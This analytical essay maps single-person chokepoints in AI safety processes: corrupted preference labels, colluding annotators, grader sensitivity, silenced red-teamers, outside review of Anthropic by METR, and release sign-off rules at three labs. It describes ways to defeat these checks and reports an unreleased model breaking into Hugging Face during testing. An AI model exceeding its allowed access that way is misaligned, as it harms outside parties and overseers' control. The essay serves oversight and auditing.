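Other researchers accept that some labels will be wrong and try to train well anyway. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every comparison its own correction term, δ:

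P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B + δ)

Here σ turns any number into a probability. Training penalises corrections, so most stay at zero, and the large ones go to labels that are inconsistent with the rest of the data. Bukharin and colleagues prove that if few enough labels are wrong, the method can recover the true scores about as accurately as from clean data, even if someone chose the wrong labels to mislead. The recovered scores become less accurate when more labels are wrong.

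In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) assume an attacker who can reverse a limited number of labels. Their defence drops or gives less weight to the comparisons whose reversal could do most harm, without trying to identify the ones the attacker reversed. This caps the damage, at least for the simplified models in their proofs. But the company also loses good data, which biases the result when there was no attack.

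This work suggests that turning a whole model against its developer's wishes would take many more bad labels than one ordinary annotator supplies. However, Bukharin and colleagues' guarantee covers only the average error over all comparisons. The dangerous subject makes up just 0.5 per cent of the invented set, so scores in that slice could be badly wrong while the average stayed low. The method's main condition, that bad labels are rare, also fails within the slice.

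### Estimating who is reliable

If several people label each item, a company can use their disagreements to estimate how accurate each one is. The classic method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who had doctors' assessments of patients in mind. It starts by treating the majority answer on each item as the truth and scoring every annotator against it. It then re-estimates the most likely answers, giving more weight to annotators who scored well, rescores everyone against the new answers, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

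For a choice between two answers, an annotator who is right with probability p gets the weight ln(p/(1 − p)). Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time has a weight of 1.39, and someone who is right 95 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.94, enough to outvote two annotators at 80 per cent. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero. Below 50 per cent the weight is negative and the calculation counts each answer as evidence for the opposite one, so a lone saboteur who is always wrong becomes quite informative.

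The method fails when a colluding group makes up most of the annotators on a slice. Suppose five people label each of the 500 dangerous items, and the same three always give the same wrong answer. They form the initial majority every time, so they score 100 per cent. The two honest annotators match that majority only when they make a mistake, so they score about 20 per cent and their weight turns negative. Repeating the calculation doesn't correct this. More labels from the same five people wouldn't help either, because three liars who agree look the same in the data as three excellent judges. Pooling the slice with the rest of the dataset could expose the group, but only if they also mislabel items elsewhere.

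Annotators can come to agree without colluding, for example because they share a supervisor or a chat room. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed with each other on 65 to 80 per cent of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95 per cent when they discussed them first. Discussion may well have improved their answers, but it also makes high agreement weak evidence of independent judgement.

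*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently people judged similar items and found a continuous spread, with no separate cluster of poor performers that a company could remove. Somebody has to choose the cut-off, and a consistent liar would pass it. Working out which annotators are reliable therefore requires outside evidence, such as test questions with known answers or an independent back-check.

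### The people who control the annotators

Whoever owns the test questions can have more influence than any annotator, because the company uses those questions to decide which annotators to keep. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. If one person writes the expected answers and makes a mistake about a dangerous subject, the company will drop the annotators who get it right.

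Whoever writes the guidelines can affect every label. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled unclear cases in a shared chat room, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Nvidia instructed annotators to consider whether code had enough explanatory comments. That instruction applied to all 8,857 coding items in the finished dataset, whereas an average annotator handled a few dozen items. An instruction about when to refuse a question on pathogens would apply just as widely, and collecting three or five labels per item would give no protection, since every annotator would be following the same instruction.

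A vendor's project manager trains the annotators, assigns the work and decides whom to drop. Nvidia's data may show this kind of influence. Scale AI's annotators, who labelled the general, science and coding items, tended to call one answer clearly better. Translated's annotators, who labelled the multilingual items, more often called it only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger verdicts, but also that the multilingual questions may have been easier, which would make the answers closer in quality. The customer may be unable to tell which explanation is right without seeing the vendor's training material.

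The specialist who writes a grading rubric is perhaps the easiest to overlook. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain and how many points each item earns, and an AI model can apply it to any number of answers. At Larch's company, one biologist writes the rubric for all 500 questions on the dangerous subject. If the rubric doesn't deduct points for hazardous detail, the AI grader may reward a dangerous answer for being thorough. No annotators are involved, so there is no disagreement between them to reveal the gap.

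### When an AI does the labelling

With AI feedback, a company writes a set of principles or grading instructions and has an AI model choose the answer that fits them better, instead of paying people to compare answers. Those choices then train the new model as human choices would. This removes thousands of people whom an outsider might approach, but it gives anyone who writes the principles or can edit the grader's instructions influence over all 100,000 comparisons instead of 200.

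Automated graders can be sensitive to small changes. Jha gave one AI judge the same 500 comparisons twice, changing only the format in which it had to write its answer, and it gave the same verdict on just 47.2 per cent of them. Of the verdicts that changed, 146 moved from answer A to answer B and 3 moved from B to A. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed between 24 and 45 per cent of verdicts, depending on which of the study's three judges was used. All three were fairly small models that anyone can download, and the strongest current models may be more consistent. Even so, an engineer who changes an output format could affect more labels than any annotator.

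Having several AI judges vote may not fix this. In *TaP* (2025), AI annotators agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time, while people agreed nearly 80 per cent of the time. The paper treats AI labels as a reliable reflection of human preferences, partly because the AI annotators also agreed closely with people. But some of the agreement between AI judges may come from similar training. Wang and colleagues mention that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that other developers used to label two widely used datasets, has a known tendency to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. Three copies of such a judge would share that bias, so a majority vote would not remove it.

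A company can keep its principles and grader instructions in one file, record every change and require a second person to approve each one. This is far easier than watching 6,400 annotators. Publishing the principles would also let outsiders look for gaps. But the company has to put these safeguards in place, and a file that one employee can edit without review is a worse chokepoint than any annotator in the examples above.

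Checking the grader's accuracy can also depend on one person. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of judging whether a model's answer was harmful. The first author supplied all the human labels, using a criterion written after a pilot round, and the paper lists this as a limitation. That is understandable in a small academic study, but if a company approves its safety grader by comparing it with one employee's labels, that employee's mistakes become part of the standard the grader has to meet.

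## Red-teamers and outside reviewers: when one person's finding or silence decides

Red-teamers can't outvote a colleague's finding the way annotators can outvote a label. If nine testers find nothing and the tenth gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tenth result counts, and the company can check it by repeating the conversation. Silencing one member of a large team therefore achieves little, because somebody else may find the same flaw, but in some fields only one person on the project would recognise it.

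### The arithmetic of a silenced tester

Suppose each of n testers works independently and has a chance p of finding a particular flaw. The team misses it only if everybody does:

P(team finds the flaw) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Three testers with a 40 per cent chance each will find it 78 per cent of the time. If someone bribes one of them to keep quiet, the figure drops to 64 per cent. The general formula for the loss is:

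loss from silencing one tester = p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

This is the chance that the silenced tester finds the flaw and nobody else does. It is 14% with three testers and less than 0.5% with ten. With a lone specialist it is the full 40%, so silencing that person leaves no chance that the flaw is reported.

The number of testers can mislead, because a team of three may contain one specialist and two generalists who have almost no chance of spotting a problem in the specialist's field. Testers may also find and miss the same flaws. Suppose each tester has a 70 per cent chance of finding any flaw in the easier half and a 10 per cent chance of finding any in the harder half. The average is still 40 per cent, but three testers together now find only 62 per cent of flaws.

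| Team | Everyone reports | Best tester silenced |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist at 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Three testers at 40% each | 78% | 64% |
| Ten testers at 40% each | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| One specialist at 40%, two generalists at 2% each | 42% | 4% |
| Three equal testers, flaws half easy and half hard | 62% | 55% |

The team in the bottom row loses only 7 points when one tester goes quiet, in large part because its testers duplicate each other's work. Even the full team succeeds on the hard flaws only 27 per cent of the time.

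None of these figures helps if every tester reports to one lead, as in the ten-person review, so testers need a second person they can send their results to.

Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways around its models' safeguards. The company counts hundreds of participants, which makes the program one of the hardest forms of testing to silence. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* sets out a goal to build a largely automated internal method that is at least as good at getting past its chemical and biological filters as all the bounty participants together. The company compared the two on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October.

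Nobody can bribe an automated system, but someone has to configure it and someone has to judge whether its findings are as serious as the bounty's. If a company closed its bounty and relied on the automated system, it would depend on the people in those two jobs instead of hundreds of independent searchers. Running both the bounty and the automated system costs more but avoids this problem.

### Why biology and chemistry are the hard cases

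A bounty participant can show that a filter fails, but it takes a specialist to judge whether the text that gets through would really help someone make a weapon.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy indicates how few specialists there are in chemical and biological weapons. Its lower threshold for these weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model reaches the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, if it can do work for which a well-funded team would otherwise need one of the world's leading experts. Anthropic suggests in a footnote that such experts number in the hundreds.

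These experts are presumably the best judges of whether a model can replace them. Suppose there are 300 of them, a tenth are willing and permitted to work with an AI company, and their knowledge divides evenly among six kinds of weapon. All the companies would then share five people for each kind. These figures are invented, except for the order of magnitude of the 300, but with numbers like these a company could sincerely want three independent testers and end up with one. The same expert might also work for several companies, so one bribe could affect the assessment of several models.

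A specialist like the virologist at Larch's company could hide a model's dangerous ability by leaving a worrying answer out of her two pages, or by avoiding the question that would produce it. Saved transcripts protect against the omitted answer, since a second virologist could read them later at a fraction of the cost of repeating the tests. An avoided question is harder to catch, because the second virologist would have to notice that it was missing. Agreeing on a list of required questions before testing starts would help, as long as the tester is not the only person who writes it.

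Companies describe their testing in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. The number of people who tested each dangerous domain is much more useful for finding chokepoints than the total number of testers. The reader also needs to know whether the testers worked separately, who set their tasks and who graded the results. A statement that "experts" tested a model for chemical and biological risks could mean one chemist and one biologist, neither of whom could check the other. If a card gives no number for a domain, it is safest to assume there was one tester until the company shows otherwise.

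### Anthropic's rule on outside review

Red-teamers examine a model, whereas outside reviewers examine the company's reasoning about it. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026 and apparently still the latest in early December, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with some passages removed. It must obtain at least one external review if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The public version is significantly redacted if the removals leave readers unable to meaningfully assess whether they agree with the report's conclusions.

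Someone who wanted to prevent a review would find it hard to manipulate the redaction condition. They would have to sway the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (outside trustees who help choose the board), because any one of the four can decide that a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees are also supposed to receive the unredacted version, and any of them could object.

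The capability condition is weaker, because it depends on the company's own conclusion about its model. But the trust can request a review of a whole report or any section even when that condition isn't met. It gained this power in April 2026, along with the power to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

Every section must have at least one outside reviewer, but Anthropic may divide the sections among reviewers by expertise. This is sensible, since few organisations understand both virology and AI research, but it means that a report with three outside reviewers may have only one for each section. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company works with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, with SecureBio and with the consultancy Accenture. An auditor who hears that three organisations evaluated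 a company should ask which of them reviewed the biology sections.

Anthropic may withhold information from reviewers only if the law forbids sharing it or if the company must withhold it to protect its legal rights. It asks reviewers to publish comments within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning, any disagreements and whether the public redactions are justified. Reviewers may not reveal confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the company.

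External reviewers cannot hold up a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report before the reviewers receive it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing external review before the board and the trust complete their own reviews. For now, a reviewer's false alarm may embarrass the company but cannot stop a release. If a reviewer keeps quiet about a problem, everyone else loses a warning.

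The rule also has a gap, because evidence that never enters a report does not count as a redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had not asked for comment on any specific redactions in that report, but the report relied heavily on unpublished evaluations, internal monitoring and a staff survey. METR did not examine whether leaving these out was appropriate.

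### Who is allowed to review

The ban on close personal relationships covers family members, romantic partners and people who share a home with someone at Anthropic. The company also says its reviewers should have reasons to be candid. For example, it does not want teams that would lose all their income and standing if Anthropic and similar companies stopped working with them. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, consults its board and needs the trust's approval. This is safer than the invented ten-person process, in which one manager appointed the whole panel, but the trust can approve only the names it receives.

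The minimum rules do not mention friendships or future jobs. During METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026, one METR team member had been discussing a role at the company, received an offer and declined it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR disclosed this and had a colleague who did not have the conflict review that person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models.

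Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the question in the paper's title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

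The point about revocation is hard to answer, because a company that can end a reviewer's access has influence over the reviewer even if it never makes a threat. METR has said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. The social ties are a reason for caution, but they don't show that METR's judgements are biased, and its published record gives some evidence that they are not. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the automated research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

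METR lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on its website. Each company might correctly count METR as its independent reviewer, but pressure on this one small organisation could then weaken the checks on all five.

### What METR saw and the public did not

METR's work at Anthropic from August to October 2026 is an example of dependence on a reviewer with exclusive access. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff put in about 27 person-weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and held about fifteen interviews. The six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case put in roughly 16 person-weeks in total.

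Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The published benchmark analysis gives 1.9 times, but other reasonable choices of method give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could argue that the pace of progress had barely changed or that it had nearly tripled.

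METR's conclusion also rests on evidence that outsiders cannot see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said the information could help other developers go faster. This may well be true, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

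The access revealed an important difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

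This difference matters because doubling is the policy's threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models in July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the private estimate was. Employees with the full report would have had to break confidence to reveal it, whereas METR had permission to publish.

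Exclusive access makes false reassurance harder to catch than exaggeration. Anthropic would have had both the evidence and a motive to object if METR had overstated the acceleration, but much less reason to object if METR had understated it. Nothing suggests that METR skewed its findings. But someone who wanted to influence a reviewer in its position would run less risk of exposure by paying for reassurance than by paying for exaggeration.

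METR is not a single-person chokepoint, because several of its staff saw the evidence and not all of them agreed with the main conclusion. Whoever edits the final text and whoever at Anthropic decides what the reviewers see may hold more exposed roles. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and partway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR was free to report this, and did. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It is harder for a company to quietly narrow a review if the reviewer can publish a list of what it asked for and did not get.

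Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists must generally trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, others can see which evaluators are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones. Where the evidence is too sensitive to publish, a second outside organisation could read the same material and write its own conclusions before seeing the first one's.

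Anthropic has since offered somewhat better terms. In October 2026 it gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up any veto over publication. The company can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the autumn assessment, by contrast, Anthropic could redact anything not already public.

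### Whether Anthropic now has to obtain a review

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that Anthropic based the determination on its overall pace and the models it expects to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that the statements can both be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go.

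The review rule fits this situation poorly. Anthropic can meet the threshold through progress it either observes or expects, but it must obtain a review only for reports that cover a model it concludes has crossed the threshold. Under a literal reading of the rule, the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, so the duty to obtain a review has not yet begun.

There is also a case for the opposite, broader reading. The policy's threshold is meant to reflect the definition of a highly capable model, and the company's plan for that stage includes review of its risk reports by at least one disinterested outside party. A footnote weakens this argument because it says the plan only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the document. Still, the broader reading seems closer to the rule's purpose, since a review is most useful before the expected models arrive.

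The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so one person may decide whether a risk report requires outside review. The trust could make that decision irrelevant by requesting a review. Anthropic's next risk report is scheduled for between November 2026 and February 2027, and an auditor should check whether the company treats outside review of that report as required or optional.

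### Whether somebody else would find out anyway

Suppressing a finding usually matters little for common jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, because other testers or ordinary users would soon expose the same flaw. Many people look for these jailbreaks, anyone can repeat them in minutes, and the finders often publish. If one in fifty of the people likely to discover a jailbreak means harm, and all are equally likely to get there first, an honest person will find it first 98 per cent of the time.

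A public report is much less likely when the flaw involves biological or chemical weapons. Few honest users ask for help with a weapon, and those who do may be unable to tell a method that works from one that only sounds plausible. Filters also stop many of them from trying. A malicious user who gets a useful answer has good reason to keep quiet about it. Months without a public report would therefore be weak evidence that the silenced specialist had found nothing, and an attack could be the first clear evidence that the specialist had found something.

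Users cannot help check a model that the company keeps for its own use. Even METR worked from records and interviews at Anthropic, and neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. Users also cannot check claims about how fast a company's research is moving, because they have no way to measure it.

False alarms are usually easier to expose, but if the only specialist raises one, the company must find another to repeat the tests, which could take weeks. Someone who bribed the first specialist to cause a delay would already have got it by the time the second disproved the finding. A company can shorten the wait by hiring the second specialist before testing begins.

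## Capability thresholds and release: whose signature decides

Testers and outside reviewers supply evidence, but someone else decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the company may release it. Anthropic's published rules give the final say to two people, and OpenAI's give it to one. Google's rules refer to a governance function. A fault tree drawn from each company's rules shows who could cause a false pass or a wrongful stop by signing, or refusing to sign, against the evidence.

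These trees cover only formal power, on the assumption that the people who decide receive honest evidence. If one person alone ran the tests or wrote the summaries, that person would add a cut set of one at any of the three companies.

### Anthropic: two signatures

Anthropic's policy does not specify what happens if its two deciders, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, disagree. If both must agree, a wrongful approval requires both to make a mistake, but either can wrongly block a decision alone. If the chief executive can overrule the officer, the chief executive can cause either error alone, and the officer can cause neither. The first reading fits the text better, because the officer's duties include approving development and deployment decisions. An auditor should still ask whether the officer has ever refused approval, and what happened next.

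The second signature adds much less protection if the same pressure can produce both. The policy describes the officer as a designated member of staff but does not specify who appoints or can remove the officer. If the chief executive can replace the officer at will, someone who controls the chief executive may not need to approach the officer to get both signatures.

The officer also has several other jobs:

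- proposing updates to the policy
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it
- overseeing how the company carries it out, including whether the work gets enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports of possible breaches
- deciding how to interpret and apply the policy in unclear cases.

The post has existed since the policy began in 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. It makes sense for one person to know the whole policy well. But an officer who could decide that a rule didn't apply could give in to pressure without signing anything false, and an interpretation attracts less attention than an approval.

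Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its systems add little to the risk that other companies' systems already create. If this argument plays a "major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the risk report. A false pass then happens only if the chief executive, the officer and enough members of both bodies all fail, and any of the four can block the report.

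The extra approvals apply only if someone first decides that the argument about competitors plays a major role. If the chief executive and the officer presented the case as resting on Anthropic's own safeguards, with competitors as background, they would not need the extra approvals. The board and the trust might object when they received the report, but the two executives would already have approved the case.

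Anthropic can also deploy a model publicly between risk reports. If it determines that the model is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. The policy does not specify who makes that determination or how the separate analysis is approved, although it sets out an approval procedure for risk reports. The policy's clearest sign-off requirement for a release between reports is the officer's general duty to approve deployments. Anyone mapping a particular release should therefore find out which procedure the company followed, because the two-signature rule may apply to only some releases.

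### OpenAI: one signature and a group of advisers

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "the CEO or a person designated by them" makes every final decision, including whether to deploy a model and whether to accept the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group only advises. The framework denies it the ability to "filibuster", so leadership can decide without it.

Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms that it can renew, and chooses its chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a majority of members may not be able to outvote the chair. The group may have wide expertise and give excellent advice, but its members are chosen by the person they advise.

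The decider alone can therefore cause a false pass (a cut set of one) unless the board steps in. The board may reverse a decision or require a different course of action, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. In an update before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee has authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. If the committee sees the full evidence before release, a compromised decider would also have to get past its members, but if it learns of the decision afterwards, it is too late to prevent the release.

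The decider, acting alone, can also block an acceptable model, though the board can reverse that decision. The advisory group cannot block anything.

The chair can be a chokepoint for a false pass without endorsing a release, by wrongly ruling that the framework doesn't cover a model. This power could matter more than the recommendation. When coverage is unclear, the group makes the final determination, and the chair settles the group's decisions. Suppose OpenAI makes a small update that turns out to have increased a model's abilities considerably. If the chair ruled it outside the framework, the model would not need the usual reports and recommendation. Leadership could still ask for them, but might have no reason to.

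The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, urges OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the advisory group. If OpenAI changed only this, a false pass would require both the decider and the chair to fail, but the chair alone could cause a wrongful stop. Leadership would also still appoint the chair, so a compromised chief executive could choose a compliant one. To make the group a real second check, OpenAI would also have to let someone else appoint the group and stop the chair from settling its decisions alone.

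The framework dates from April 2025, and parts of it are out of date. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite in August 2026, after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for hacking ability. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had expected to update the framework again before any model reached a critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model critical under the existing framework. OpenAI does not seem to have published a new framework by early December, and its May 2026 governance document, written to meet legal requirements, refers readers to the 2025 rules for how the company makes deployment decisions.

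That document names one more body, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, who oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes. It does not say whether the directors can stop a release that the chief executive in the United States has approved.

Even who staffs the reports is disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains. An auditor can avoid the argument about the team's name by asking who compiled the reports on the last two models.

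Misjudging whether a model has reached a threshold can also cause harm well before release. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to the chief scientist's account in Constantin's report. OpenAI now requires the new monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, so someone must judge which models have reached that level.

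OpenAI is also moving formal decisions to an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says it is working on a framework for this. If the plan goes ahead, the map will need to include whoever accepts that documentation as well as whoever approves the release.

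### Google: a governance function

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1 (April 2026), covers Google DeepMind's models. If a model has reached one of the framework's capability levels, Google may deploy it externally only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For the more serious levels, this includes reviewing a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. Some risky internal uses need the same approval.

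Google says responsibilities are clearly defined and allocated across the organisation, but its governance section gives no names or voting rules. The function that gives final approval could be a committee of twelve or one vice-president, so an outsider cannot derive the cut sets for that approval. In July, the Future of Life Institute called the arrangement unclear and urged the company to establish clear decision-making authority and appoint an executive risk officer.

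Secrecy about who decides makes it harder for a stranger to work out whom to pressure. It doesn't protect against colleagues who already know, and it prevents outsiders from checking whether the decision rests on one person.

The rules show which earlier decisions to check. Google deems a model's risk acceptable if its assessment finds that the model has reached none of the capability levels. The governance function reviews only models that have reached one, so a wrong finding of "not reached" could lead to a false pass without that review. Somebody also decides whether a later version of a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. If they wrongly decide that it hasn't, the tests might not be run at all.

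The table compares the rules, assuming that both signatures count at Anthropic.

| Decision | Who decides | False pass requires | Wrongful stop requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Both | Either |
| Anthropic, case resting heavily on competitors' risks | The same two, the board and the trust | Both executives and enough members of each body | Either executive, or enough members of either body |
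| OpenAI, release | Chief executive or designated person | The decider, unless the board reverses the decision in time | The decider, unless the board reverses the decision |
| OpenAI, whether the framework covers a model | Safety Advisory Group, with its chair settling the matter | The chair, unless leadership steps in | Does not apply, since coverage only leads to assessment |
| Google, model at a capability level | "Appropriate governance function" | Unknown | Unknown |

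Anthropic's ordinary rule is less likely than OpenAI's to approve an unsafe release, provided the officer can really refuse. It is more likely to block a safe one, because it gives two people a veto and describes no appeal. That seems a reasonable trade, since a bad release could kill people, while a delay loses money.

### The 16 answers on Claude Opus 4.6

The people who sign rely on a judgement about what the model can do, and that judgement can rest on very little evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. The model scored too well on most of the company's automated tests for them to rule this out, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

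According to the model's system card, the question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if Anthropic improved the software and tools around it. After some follow-up, Anthropic counted none of the 16 as believing that it could. METR criticised how Anthropic had counted one of them. Anthropic determined that the model was below the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling out that the model had reached it required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

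A unanimous answer from 16 people is good evidence only if they were likely to notice the ability. Suppose the model could have done the job, and each respondent, judging separately, had a 30 per cent chance of recognising this. The probability that all 16 missed it would be 0.3 per cent (0.7¹⁶). If each had a 10 per cent chance, that probability would rise to 19 per cent. Colleagues who use the model in similar ways and discuss it with each other do not judge separately, so the true probability that they all missed it could be higher.

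One different answer would have ended the unanimity, and nine would have made a majority the other way. The number needed to change the decision is less clear. Since October 2024 Anthropic had required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance. By that standard, one or two well-informed people who thought the model could do the job might have undermined the case. But the company could also have listened to their reasons and disagreed, since nobody had promised to treat the survey as a vote.

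The missing pass mark affects who is worth pressuring. If a single "yes" would have been decisive, any respondent could have caused a wrongful stop, while an attacker who wanted a false pass would have had to silence everyone inclined to say "yes". The person running the survey would have been an easier target, because whoever chooses the 16 respondents, words the question, asks the follow-ups and records the answers can influence the result without changing anybody's mind. METR's objection was about the recording of the answers.

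A company can make such a survey harder to manipulate with little effort. Before anyone answers, it can fix the question, the list of respondents and the number of "yes" answers that would trigger further work. It can also keep the original answers separate from any later revisions, and have a second person classify the answers without seeing the first person's results.

A wrong answer would have mattered less in this case than it might seem. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write an affirmative case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explained how the company had reduced them. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded that one, and it published the report on Opus 4.6 alongside its determination. Taking the precaution without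 waiting for a firm answer meant that much less depended on the survey, and is one of the better ways to deal with a chokepoint that depends on a close call.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the threshold when it rewrote the whole policy. Under the current version, Anthropic would count the new threshold as met if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, the possibility METR investigated in the autumn. It is harder to judge this threshold by asking a few colleagues about junior staff. But somebody still has to choose how to measure the pace, and METR's estimates varied widely with the method.

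In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold to address a case in which AI tools make research dramatically faster but other factors slow it down, so the overall pace stays the same. The company would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. This choice is defensible, but it means a model could speed up research a great deal without crossing the threshold. The chief executive and the officer, who apply the threshold, can propose such changes, but the board must approve them after consulting the trust.

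### Checks that prevent and checks that only reveal

Anthropic has several arrangements that could expose a bad decision. Whether they could stop one depends mostly on when they take effect.

Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to get the unredacted risk report. Now at least 200 employees get it, and the rest of those staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is sensitive enough to need tighter control inside a growing company. An outsider still could not hope to bribe 200 readers. But sharing the report with them mainly makes a bad decision hard to hide, because they get the final version and would normally object only after the chief executive and the officer had approved it.

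Having many readers can also make a review look more reliable than it is. If each of 200 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of spotting and reporting a flaw, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 87 per cent. If only five of them understood the biology section, the chance that anyone would report a flaw there would be about 5 per cent. An auditor should ask who chooses the readers and how many specialise in each field.

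An earlier step has more power to prevent mistakes. Before the two executives decide, the company asks staff for comprehensive feedback on weaknesses in the draft, and the executives receive that feedback with the report. The board and the trust also receive it, so ignoring a serious objection is risky for the executives. But the policy does not require them to answer each objection, and it sets no minimum number of people the company must ask.

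Anthropic employees can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and protect the person from retaliation. Under an update published in March 2026, employees can also inquire informally about a possible violation, which may help someone who is worried but unsure.

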